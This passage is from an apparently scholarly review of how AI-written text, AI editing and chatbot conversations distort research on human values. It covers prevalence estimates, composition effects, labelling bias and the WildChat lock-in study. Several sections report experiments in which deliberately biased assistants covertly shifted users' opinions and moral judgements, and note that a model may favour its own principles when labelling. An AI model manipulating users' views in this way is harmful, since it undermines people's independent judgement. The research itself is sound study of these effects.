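The word frequencies also go out of date. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) tracked 300 words typical of AI in the abstracts of 17 million research papers. It found that their use rose sharply from 2023, but warns that the approach may stop working as models and habits change. If people adopt "meticulous" in their own writing, the method will count some of their sentences as AI text. Researchers therefore need new AI samples for each period, type of text and language. There is little earlier work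 on languages other than English. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of how AI text differs from human text. Forty covered English, and no other language appeared in more than two. Only nine of the 44 studies tried more than one prompt.

### How common AI text has become

The best current estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots. They combined two detectors, estimated error rates separately for different kinds of pages, and weighted the results to represent all pages with enough text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. Estimates for other sources cover different dates and use different methods:

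| Texts | Date | Estimated share with AI text | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the most central sites | August 2026 | 11.6% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the least central sites | August 2026 | 27.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Long LinkedIn posts | 2026 | Over 40% | Wu and colleagues, citing another estimate |
| Reviews for an AI conference | 2026 | 21% | Abdulhai and colleagues, citing another analysis |
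| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | About 9% | Visokay and colleagues, citing the newspaper audit |
| Computer science papers on arXiv | 2024 | 17.5% | Cunningham and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Mathematics papers on arXiv | 2024 | 5% | Cunningham and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Abstracts in the medical database PubMed | 2024 | At least 13.5% | Cunningham and colleagues, citing earlier work |
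| Long Reddit comments | 2022–2024 | Very low overall, at most 8.5% in any forum in one month | La Cava and colleagues |

The web figure counts a page even if AI only edited it, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 24% of the words. The snapshots also include old pages that are still online, so the share among newly written pages is probably higher. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 8.1 points a year until August 2026.

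A site is central if many other well-connected sites link to it. The most central group includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the least central consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Differences in language, length and type of web address explain very little of the gap in AI text between the two groups. This gap is a problem for research on values because personal sites are where individuals are most likely to write about their own lives. However, the researchers didn't report a separate figure for personal sites, which may contain less AI text than business pages.

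English-only pages had an estimated AI share of 32.8%, compared with 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English estimate is less certain because it depends on the detector's poor performance in other languages. If the detector finds more than 36% of recent non-English AI text, the true share for those pages is below 17%.

The Reddit figures are low partly because La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only if the detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being AI text. Discussion forums, which are especially useful for studying values, had the lowest shares. Their highest share was 1.3%, in the politics forum in September 2023. People who want to argue for their own views may have less reason to let AI write for them. The data end in 2024, so they don't show how common AI text is on Reddit now.

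*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that AI-written comments did not increase faster in forums where people ask for information than in comparison forums. They may have increased in both.

### How AI rewriting changes expressed values

The most direct evidence comes from Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), in *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics*. They asked people in India and the United States to reply to hostile Reddit threads about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 then rewrote the replies to make them more constructive. The researchers labelled Schwartz's ten values in 336 pairs of original and rewritten comments:

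| Value | Share of value labels in people's comments | Share after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% |

The share of conservation values fell by about half, while the shares of benevolence and universalism rose. The change was greatest for people who opposed same-sex marriage. In their comments, tradition fell from 29.9% of the labels to 9.4%. When GPT-4 changed the values in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, 91% of these changes also moved the comment towards a neutral or supportive position. One man wrote that gay marriage would harm India's culture, and GPT-4 rewrote his comment to argue that it wouldn't.

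These results probably overstate the effect of everyday AI editing. The instructions called for respectful and balanced comments, which already favour benevolence and universalism. Both topics were unusually divisive, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Someone who only wants their spelling corrected should see a smaller change.

But even light editing can change meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and asked three more recent models to revise them. The models changed the content more than the students' own revisions did, and they moved different essays in the same direction. Even when told to correct only the grammar, they changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. In correcting the grammar, a model removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until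 it could introduce the cars efficiently. In a separate experiment, people who relied heavily on AI produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side on whether money leads to happiness.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about whether AI rewriting preserves meaning. They had three older models polish texts, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. But these scores mostly measure whether two texts cover the same content. Comments for and against a policy can score high because they share a subject, so the result doesn't rule out changes in the values a text expresses.

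The same study tested how polishing affects attempts to infer people's traits from their writing. The researchers trained programs on original texts by people whose traits they knew, then applied these programs to the polished versions. Accuracy, measured by F1, fell by about six points on average:

| Trait | Original texts | Polished texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
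| Political affiliation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Polishing removed almost all the information about age that the programs could use, and roughly half of the information about moral values. Some of this loss may have occurred because the programs had never seen polished text, so training them on it might help.

The errors were also systematic. When GPT-3.5 had polished a text, the programs were more likely to judge its author to be a Democrat, or to be older, less empathic or more concerned with morality than they really were. A researcher who trained a program on posts from 2020 and applied it to posts from 2026 could therefore report a shift to the left that was caused entirely by writing assistants.

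AI editing can also remove clues about whose values a text expresses. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that AI rewrites of personal stories had fewer first-person words and a more abstract style. Helen's remark about her grandfather's name is good evidence that tradition or family matters to her. It would be weaker evidence if AI had changed it to "Let's honour our history", which anyone could have written.

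### How AI text can produce a trend

Suppose people express a value in 10% of their texts and AI expresses it in 16%. If AI's share rises from zero to 24%, the overall prevalence becomes

0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 16% = 11.4%

The value appears to have risen by 1.4 points, although no person's writing or priorities have changed. Australian views on obedience took almost three years to change that much. The apparent rise is a composition effect, with human and AI texts as the subgroups. If AI's share kept growing by 8.1 points a year, as it recently has on the web, the value would keep rising by about half a point a year (0.08 × 6), the same rate as the Australian trend.

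Values that AI expresses less often than people do would appear to decline. If tradition appears in 10% of texts written by people and 5% of those written by AI, it would appear in 8.8% of all texts when AI writes 24% of them. An apparent fall in tradition and rise in universalism would look plausible, because surveys show that many countries have moved towards secular and self-expression values. Schwartz's circle offers a partial check, because a real move away from conservation should usually strengthen its opposite, openness to change. Shahid and colleagues found no significant increase in self-direction or stimulation, which are both openness values, after AI rewriting.

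The calculation assumes that AI causes the difference between 10% and 16%, but people may use AI for different kinds of writing. Wu and colleagues found that the fifth of LinkedIn authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth who used it least. The heaviest users also wrote more about jobs. If 16% of posts about jobs appeal to achievement whether a person or AI writes them, AI has not distorted the record. It is therefore better to compare AI and human texts on the same subject, and better still to compare a person's draft with the AI-edited version.

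AI users may also come to write a larger share of the posts. LinkedIn authors whose AI use increased posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the study period, and their posts became 6.8% longer. Authors whose AI use stayed about the same posted 5.7% less often. Giving each person equal weight, as described earlier, would reduce this effect but wouldn't remove the AI text.

### Ways to limit the contamination

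The simplest protection against AI-written text is to use copies saved before late 2022. These are good for training value classifiers, measuring a detector's false positives and establishing a baseline. The copy itself must be old, because the author of a 2019 page may have since revised it with AI. But old collections can't show how values have changed since 2022, and a classifier trained on them will gradually become less suited to current language.

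Researchers can continue a series by removing flagged texts, but the result depends on the detector. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.80 and 12% of texts flagged, only 2.7% of the remaining texts would come from AI, but 22% of the deleted texts would have been written by people. With a 24% AI share and a sensitivity of only 0.36, about 17% of the remaining texts would still come from AI. The value in the earlier example would then appear in 11.0% of the remaining texts, compared with 10% of texts written by people.

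Deleting posts with high AI scores can also change whose writing remains. Average AI scores on LinkedIn were higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain, so the remaining sample would be more American and British. It would also contain more writing about politics. People who rely on AI to write in a second language might disappear from it almost completely. As AI use spreads, the researcher would delete more posts each year, which could produce a trend even if people's values stayed the same.

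Instead of deleting anything, the researcher can calculate a range for human writing:

human prevalence = (total prevalence − AI share × AI prevalence) ÷ (1 − AI share)

If 11.4% of all texts express a value and 24% of the texts were written with AI, the rate among human-written texts could be anywhere from zero to 15% when nothing is known about how often AI expresses the value. If tests show that AI expresses it in 8% to 20% of texts, the range narrows to between 8.7% and 12.5%. Reporting this range shows the uncertainty that a single corrected number would hide, but a trend as fast as the Australian one would take more than seven years to cross it. Uncertainty about AI's share of the texts would widen the range.

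The most reliable evidence is writing whose origin the researcher can verify. One collection that Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors contains 353 English texts by recruited authors and records how much of each text a language model produced. Such collections are small and expensive to make. Participants know they are being observed, and they write about subjects they might not have chosen. Unless someone supervises them, they can also copy text from an AI assistant on another device.

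Donated chat histories could provide some of this evidence from ordinary use. When Helen asks ChatGPT to polish her post, her history contains both her draft and the edited version. If she donates it, a researcher could compare the values in the two and check which one she published. Repeating this each year with many donors would show how much AI editing alters the values people express as the models change, at least for people who write a draft first.

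## Circularity when AI takes part in the text and its analysis

AI assistants can influence people's messages, their later posts and sometimes their opinions. Researchers often use similar models to label the values in those texts, so an apparent trend in people's values may partly come from the models. A donated chat history can show which words an assistant supplied, but not what the person would have written if they had never used one.

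Suppose Omar asks Claude whether to lend his brother money. Claude mentions his financial security, and Omar answers, "You're right, I need some security too." That evening he uses an AI writing assistant to write a post about family and money. A year later, a researcher has Claude label the conversation and the post, and a company trains its next model on both. Each step could increase the emphasis on security in the data, whether or not Omar's priorities have changed.

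### How replies affect what users say next

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much people and ChatGPT copy each other's words in WildChat:

convergence = chance of using a word when the other side has just used it − overall chance of using it

Across 100 common nouns, English-speaking users were on average about 14 percentage points more likely than usual to use a noun if ChatGPT's last message contained it, a score of 0.141. People talking to other people scored between 0.103 and 0.132, so users copied ChatGPT about as much as they would copy a person. ChatGPT copied its users far more, with a score of 0.442. Some of this convergence only reflects a shared subject, since both sides of a conversation about a loan will mention money.

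When Omar repeats Claude's word "security", the transcript looks the same whether he is using it for a worry he already had or has reconsidered what matters to him. Counting the word as a new priority would be a measurement error in the first case, but the second could be the start of a real change.

Researchers who score whole conversations have a bigger problem, because the assistant writes much of the moral language. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, analysed 15,881 WildChat conversations with a classifier that scores five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. ChatGPT scored higher than its users on all five. Its total score was highest for GPT-3.5 and lowest for GPT-4.1 Mini, so moral language in whole conversations could decline as newer models replace older ones, even if users' writing doesn't change. The models may have had different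 users and tasks, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

Users also react to replies they dislike. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a language model classified follow-up messages in WildChat and found that 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn retried an earlier request and included feedback. Someone who keeps writing "shorter, please" may only be reacting to long replies, but a value classifier could record that they value efficiency.

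### Claude's values across models and languages

The replies that users react to differ between versions of an assistant. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured these differences in four steps:

1. The researchers took the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues had found in Claude's messages and grouped similar ones by hand, which left 339.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models and 20 languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.
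3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. The researchers used the same process to identify the user's values, the task and the topic.
4. They adjusted for the task, topic and user's values, and used a statistical method to find values that tended to appear together.

This produced four axes: deference to the user's wishes versus caution about risks, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour about uncertainty versus execution, meaning a polished and confident answer. Together they account for only 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. The ends of an axis aren't always opposites, since depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation.

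The table gives each model's average distance from the overall mean, in standard deviations:

| Model | Deference or caution | Warmth or rigour | Depth or brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Deference, 0.14 | Warmth, 0.17 | Brevity, 0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Deference, 0.09 | Rigour, 0.10 | Brevity, 0.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution, 0.24 | Rigour, about 0.07 | Depth, 0.23 |

The 0.07 is an estimate from the other two models' figures, since the three equally sized samples should average zero. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

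These differences are small compared with the variation between individual conversations. The largest, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. But the average of 5,000 conversations has a standard error of only about 0.014 standard deviations, so a switch between these models would be obvious in a chart of monthly averages.

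Claude's replies differed most between languages on warmth and rigour, and on candour and execution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most candid in Dutch and leaned most towards execution in Indonesian. If more Hindi speakers started using Claude, its average reply would therefore become warmer even if Claude stayed the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the models under study. Anthropic checked some labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out remaining language bias. The results match the models' reputations among users and staff, but The Decoder points out that this isn't an independent check, because Anthropic had itself described the models in similar terms.

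Adjusting for users' values is useful because cautious people might prefer a cautious model. But if Opus 4.7's warnings lead users to mention risks, the adjustment treats those mentions as the users' own and subtracts part of the model's effect. The adjustment may also be incomplete, because people who choose different models can differ in ways the labels don't capture.

### Why a new model can look like a change in users

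Suppose 10% of users mention safety in their first message, whichever version of an assistant they use. Of the others, 5% mention it later if the assistant brings it up. The old version brings it up in 20% of conversations and the new one in 40%. The share of users who mention safety is then

old version: 10% + 90% × 20% × 5% = 10.9%

new version: 10% + 90% × 40% × 5% = 11.8%

The share rises by 0.9 points, nearly as much as Australian views on obedience change in two years, even though the priorities users bring to the conversation haven't changed. If users switch over several months instead of on one day, the rise will look like a gradual change in values.

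Users' values can also appear to move in the opposite direction to the assistant's. Opus 4.7 leans towards depth, so more of its users may ask for brief answers. A classifier would then label more users as valuing efficiency while Claude expresses that value less.

### Writing assistants and people's opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts.

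People who used the supportive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the supportive assistant's users said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The two assistants shifted survey answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

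Convenience explains only part of this. The assistant wrote just 11.5% of sentences in full, and even people who spent four to six minutes on their posts shifted towards its view. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced.

The opinions in the posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the survey answers. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but someone who read only the posts would probably have overestimated how much people's opinions changed. This loop therefore changes people's opinions and also introduces an error in measuring that change.

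Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with better controls, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Those who received biased suggestions from GPT-3.5 ended up nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also shifted views more than reading the same arguments in a list did.

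About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their attitudes shifted too. They chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. If the finding is right, an AI detector would find no AI text in their essays, and deleting AI text would leave the assistant's influence in the data.

The second experiment measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received biased AI suggestions moved away from their earlier positions, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Across both experiments, about three-quarters of people who received AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science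 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers in both projects biased the assistants on purpose and measured opinions on single issues soon afterwards. Everyday assistants probably have weaker leanings.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such effects last. They had 53 people rate immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for a stricter view on acts rated below it. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, average ratings of the acts it had defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral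 chatbot changed little.

High ratings tend to fall on a second measurement even without persuasion. The acts in the neutral condition started much closer to the middle, so their ratings would be expected to fall less. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, two weeks is a short time, and judgements of particular acts are narrower than values.

### When the labelling model has leanings of its own

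*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on average, language models rate violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. This doesn't show that their labels are biased, because a model that rates disloyalty as a minor fault may still recognise a post about loyalty.

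Labels differ between models. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues had 20 models choose the main Schwartz value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each value. The best model chose correctly 86% of the time, and the average was 68%. The models recognised universalism in fewer than half of the texts that expressed it, usually choosing benevolence instead. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made this mistake 80% of the time.

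These errors also changed the overall profile. Conservation values made up 29.9% of the correct labels but 26.9% of the models' labels, while the share for openness to change was about five points higher in the models' labels. A researcher who used human labels for old posts and model labels for new ones could mistake these differences for a population becoming less traditional.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found that models can err in opposite directions. In a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it, but of three small, older models, one estimated 27.9% and the other two 43.9%. In another set, 43% of tweets were hate speech. One model's estimate was exactly right because its errors cancelled out, while the others estimated 75.2% and 70.6%. Switching models halfway through a study could therefore create a trend or reverse one.

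Other studies are more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models' labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found no consistent favouritism towards any group. How well the models agreed with people depended mainly on how much people disagreed with each other about a text. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that models disagree with each other most on the texts that divide people. Many differences between labels may therefore come from ambiguous texts rather than from a model's values.

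None of these studies shows that a model's own values cause its labelling errors. The concern is still reasonable when Claude labels its own conversations, and AI News notes that Claude may favour its own principles when sorting values into categories. A wrong label is only a measurement error, because it does not change the person who wrote the text.

### When later models learn from the result

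Companies can train new models on text that earlier models influenced. The paper on real-world interaction, for example, describes training models on users' conversations. If training treats Omar's "You're right" as approval, the next model may learn to bring up financial security more often.

Suppose people express a value in 20% of their texts, and 24% of the training texts come from the previous model. Further training then adds ten points to whatever the new model has learned:

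new model = 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × previous model + 10 points

A first model trained only on human text would express the value 30% of the time. The next would reach 32.4%, and later ones would settle at about 33.2%. If half the training text came from models, the rate would settle at 40%. Training on model output therefore amplifies the models' leaning, but the effect levels off unless people begin to write like the models and the 20% rate in human text rises too. The effect is an error in measuring human values, which themselves change only if people adopt the models' priorities.

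Models can also influence the human labels that researchers use to check them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed, and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from judging values, but this result is a good reason to hide a model's labels from annotators.

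Even the test by Chetvergov and colleagues used models to select its texts. A text was eligible only if two models gave it the same label, which happened for about a third of the candidates. Two people then labelled each selected text, and both chose the models' label for 61% of them. The test set probably leaves out many texts that are hard for models to label, so accuracy on ordinary posts may be lower.

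### Tests that break the loops

**Analysing only opening messages** excludes the influence of the assistant's replies in the same conversation. Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in copying as conversations went on, so excluding only the later messages would not be enough. Earlier conversations may still have changed what a user asks for, and another AI may have written the opening message. Opening messages also leave out values that people mention only after they start explaining themselves.

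**Label with unrelated models and with people.** *DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, used labelling models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and checked whether each treated its own family differently. The same check for values could use this formula:

own-family bias = gap between Claude and the other labellers on Claude's replies − the same gap on other assistants' replies

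If Claude finds caution in 30% of its own replies and the others find it in 24%, the first gap is six points. If Claude finds it in 22% of ChatGPT's replies and the others find it in 20%, the second gap is two points. The bias is the difference between the two gaps, which is four points. Models don't always favour answers from similar models. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), two of six models gave lower marks to answers from models that generate text the same way they do.

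Using models from several companies doesn't remove the errors those models share. All three of Kotte's models underestimated opposition to abortion, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families. Human labels can expose shared errors, but Epstein and colleagues found that people's own values affect what they see in a text.

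A company could give a new version of its assistant to a random half of its users for several months. If users' expressed values changed by the same amount in both halves, the new version probably wouldn't be the cause. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses random assignment in a smaller experiment. Its 124 participants answered moral dilemmas alone, then discussed them a week later with an assistant that favoured either moral rules or the best overall consequences. The researchers measured them again two weeks after that. This design can separate the effects of the two assistants, but it can't isolate an influence they share. In chat logs, a difference between the groups could also be in users' wording rather than their values.

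Researchers could ask a randomly chosen group to avoid AI assistants, then compare its answers to a values questionnaire and its supervised writing with those of people free to use them. This would detect influences that all assistants share. However, few people would give up AI for years, and some who agreed to would use it anyway. Those who did avoid it would still read posts and talk to friends whom AI had influenced, so the comparison would miss any effect that had already spread through the population.

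### Should AI-shaped expressions count?

One view is that researchers should remove AI-shaped expressions because they distort the measurement. If Omar repeats Claude's word or accepts a suggested sentence, the text is weaker evidence of his own priorities. The social media experiment supports this view, because people's posts changed much more than their opinions did. One company's update could also change millions of texts in the same direction at once, which would make the error much harder to average out.

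The opposing view is that AI now changes people, as parents, friends and newspapers do. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this view when they argue for treating a model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people. Researchers don't discard a sentence because its author got the idea from a friend, and users seem to copy ChatGPT's words about as much as another person's. A study that removed every AI influence would describe people as they might have been without AI, so it would miss any value change that AI had caused.

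The second view is more convincing about people's values, and the first is more convincing about the words in a text. If Omar gives security a higher priority in a questionnaire he answers without help, and still does so a year later, his values have changed, even if Claude started the change. If security appears only in his chats with Claude, the record has changed, but his values may not have. It makes sense to keep all the texts, mark which parts an assistant wrote or prompted, and calculate the trend with and without those parts to see how much they contribute.

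## Testing for a trend: the study of WildChat messages

If assistants learn from people and people pick up ideas from assistants, the range of ideas in users' messages might shrink. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in a year of WildChat conversations. Theirs is one of the few studies to test for a trend in what an assistant's users write about morality, politics and religion, but it measures the variety of users' concepts, not the priority they give to any value.

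### The lock-in hypothesis

The researchers use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade. They think double counting could cause it. Suppose Priya tells an assistant that a local dam is unsafe. The company trains its next model on conversations like Priya's, and when she asks about the dam again, the assistant agrees with her. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the answer partly reflects her own earlier opinion.

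In the researchers' mathematical model, many people and one assistant estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements. The assistant pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person then treats as new evidence. The group settles on a wrong answer if

number of people × assistant's trust in people × people's trust in the assistant > 1

A trust of 1 means considering someone else's belief as reliable as one's own. With 100 people, the group goes wrong if both trust levels are above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the right answer. Qiu and colleagues add that fact-checking and other outside information could counteract the loop. The model fits factual beliefs better than values, because people who disagree about whether security should outrank freedom aren't estimating the same quantity.

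Complete lock-in could take a long time to appear, so the researchers used falling diversity as an early sign. They tested two hypotheses:

1. The concepts in users' messages become less diverse over time.
2. The trend turns downward when a new GPT version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one.

### From conversations to a tree of concepts

The data consist of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year from April 2023. For most of their tests, the researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others. Most of these came from programs that used the site to get free access to GPT.

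They then turned the text into concepts in three steps:

1. A small language model listed the concepts that the user and the assistant had each mentioned or implied. In one example from its instructions, a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", the supposed practice of moving one's mind into another reality. The user's concepts include "government", "spirituality" and "conspiracy theory".
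2. A second model converted each concept into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree. Specific concepts sit at the ends of the branches, similar ones share a small branch, and the root contains everything.
3. GPT-4o-mini picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers call these "value-laden" and based their main analysis on them.

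### Lineage diversity

Many measures of diversity treat "Catholic" and "Protestant" as no more alike than "Catholic" and "income tax". The researchers devised lineage diversity to take account of such similarities. It compares random pairs of concepts by the size of the smallest branch that contains both:

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of whole tree ÷ shared branch) ÷ log(whole tree)

The sizes are numbers of nodes, or points in the tree. A score of 1 means all the concepts are unrelated, and a score of 0 means they are all identical.

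Suppose a tree has 10,000 nodes. Half the pairs meet only at the root, so their ratio is 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1. The other half meet in a branch of 100 nodes, which gives a ratio of 100. The average is 50.5, and the score is

1 − log(50.5) ÷ log(10,000) = 1 − 1.70 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.57

Since the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a few very close pairs can outweigh many distant ones. Suppose one in 1,000 pairs in this tree consists of the same concept twice and all the others meet at the root. The identical pairs have a ratio of 10,000, so the average rises from 1 to about 11 and the score falls from 1 to 0.74. A concept that makes up about 3% of all mentions would produce that many identical pairs. If a few classes of students all asked about the same essay question on abortion, the score could fall noticeably even though everyone else wrote about the same things as before. The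 filter for templated prompts would miss these messages if the students worded them differently.

### Looking for a change of slope

Many things change gradually over a year, including who uses a service and what for. A regression kink design tries to separate the effect of an event from these gradual changes by looking for an abrupt change of slope on a known date. The researcher fits one curve to the data before that date and another to the data after it, then tests whether their slopes differ where they meet. If both curves are straight lines, this is the model described earlier for platform changes, without the jump.

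A downward kink, meaning a decrease in slope, can appear even when diversity never falls. If diversity rises by 0.003 a week before an update and by 0.001 a week afterwards, the slope changes by −0.002. The change is the same if diversity falls by 0.001 a week before the update and by 0.003 a week afterwards.

Qiu and colleagues dated each update by when WildChat switched to the new version, which was usually later than OpenAI's release date. They had enough data to test two GPT-3.5 updates and one GPT-4 update. WildChat's creators had suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 to save money (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, *WildChat*, 2024). This probably ruled out a test of the earlier GPT-4 update.

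The researchers also ran a regression on the most active 1% of users to test whether the same person's messages were less diverse after more updates. It adjusts for time, language, message length and several other factors. For value-laden concepts, it covers 181 users and 3,556 observations.

### Results that disagree

On the main measure, value-laden concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 and more diverse in conversations with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant, so the first hypothesis held only for GPT-4. Users could choose between the models, which ran as separate services, so people who switched may have contributed to the difference. Qiu and colleagues suspect that specialised work moved between the models, but they doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

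The results supported the second hypothesis more strongly. The slope of diversity fell significantly at all three updates. With GPT-3.5, diversity rose over the year as a whole, so some of the change may have been slower growth rather than decline.

The researchers repeated the tests with other measures. Depth diversity uses how high in the tree two concepts meet. Topic entropy measures how evenly concepts are spread over separate topics, and Jaccard distance measures how little two conversations' topics overlap. The results for GPT-3.5 and for individual users depend heavily on the measure:

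| Measure | Trend with GPT-3.5 | Slope at the second GPT-3.5 update | Per-user effect of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | Rose | Turned down | Down, p = 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts, templated prompts included | Fell | Turned down | Down, p = 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, all concepts, templated prompts removed | Rose | No significant change | Down, p = 0.35 |
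| Depth diversity, value-laden concepts | Fell | No significant change | Down, p = 0.98 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden concepts | No significant trend | No significant change | Down, p = 0.04 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden concepts | Rose | No significant change | Down, p = 0.03 |

The first GPT-3.5 update gave a significant result on all six measures. The evidence is also broad for the GPT-4 update, but much weaker for the second GPT-3.5 update.

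A p-value of 0.07 means that if updates had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 7% of the time. The estimated effect is also small. Each update went with a fall of about an eighth of a standard deviation of the variation that the regression left unexplained. All six per-user estimates are negative, but they come from overlapping sets of conversations, so they are weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. The two statistically significant estimates use measures that ignore how similar different topics are, so the researchers treat those measures as secondary.

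The hypothesis also came partly from data. In an earlier abstract for the project, Qiu and colleagues wrote that a loss of diversity in real ChatGPT use had prompted the study. If they first saw the decline in these same conversations, the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### What the simulations add

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, using GPT-4.1 Nano for all 100 artificial users. Each user began with an opinion on a topic from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, such as whether population decline will be good for future generations. In every round, the users consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's opinions, and then updated their own. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

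The instructions made this outcome more likely. They described the authority as an expert, told the artificial users how far to trust it, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The authority had to choose from opinions that already existed, and no new evidence was introduced. A real person could decide that both sides have a point, or change their mind after reading a news report.

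The simulations show that the loop can produce convergence under these conditions, and that diversity falls before the group has fully converged. Researchers could use them to find out how much trust is needed for convergence but, as with other simulated users, they can't use them to find out how real people change.

### Does topic diversity measure values?

The concept tree records what people write about, but not which side they take or what they would give up for it. Suppose 100 users discuss immigration in January. Half want open borders out of concern for all people, and half want closed borders for security. By June, all 100 want closed borders. The values they express have changed a lot, but "immigration" and "border" may appear as often as before, so the score may barely move. If half of them had instead switched to discussing abortion because of a court ruling, the score could change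 even though their priorities had not.

The selection of concepts is also narrow for a study of values. Someone who turns down a promotion to look after a parent expresses benevolence, but "promotion" and "elderly care" might not rank among the 2.5% of concepts closest to morality, politics or religion.

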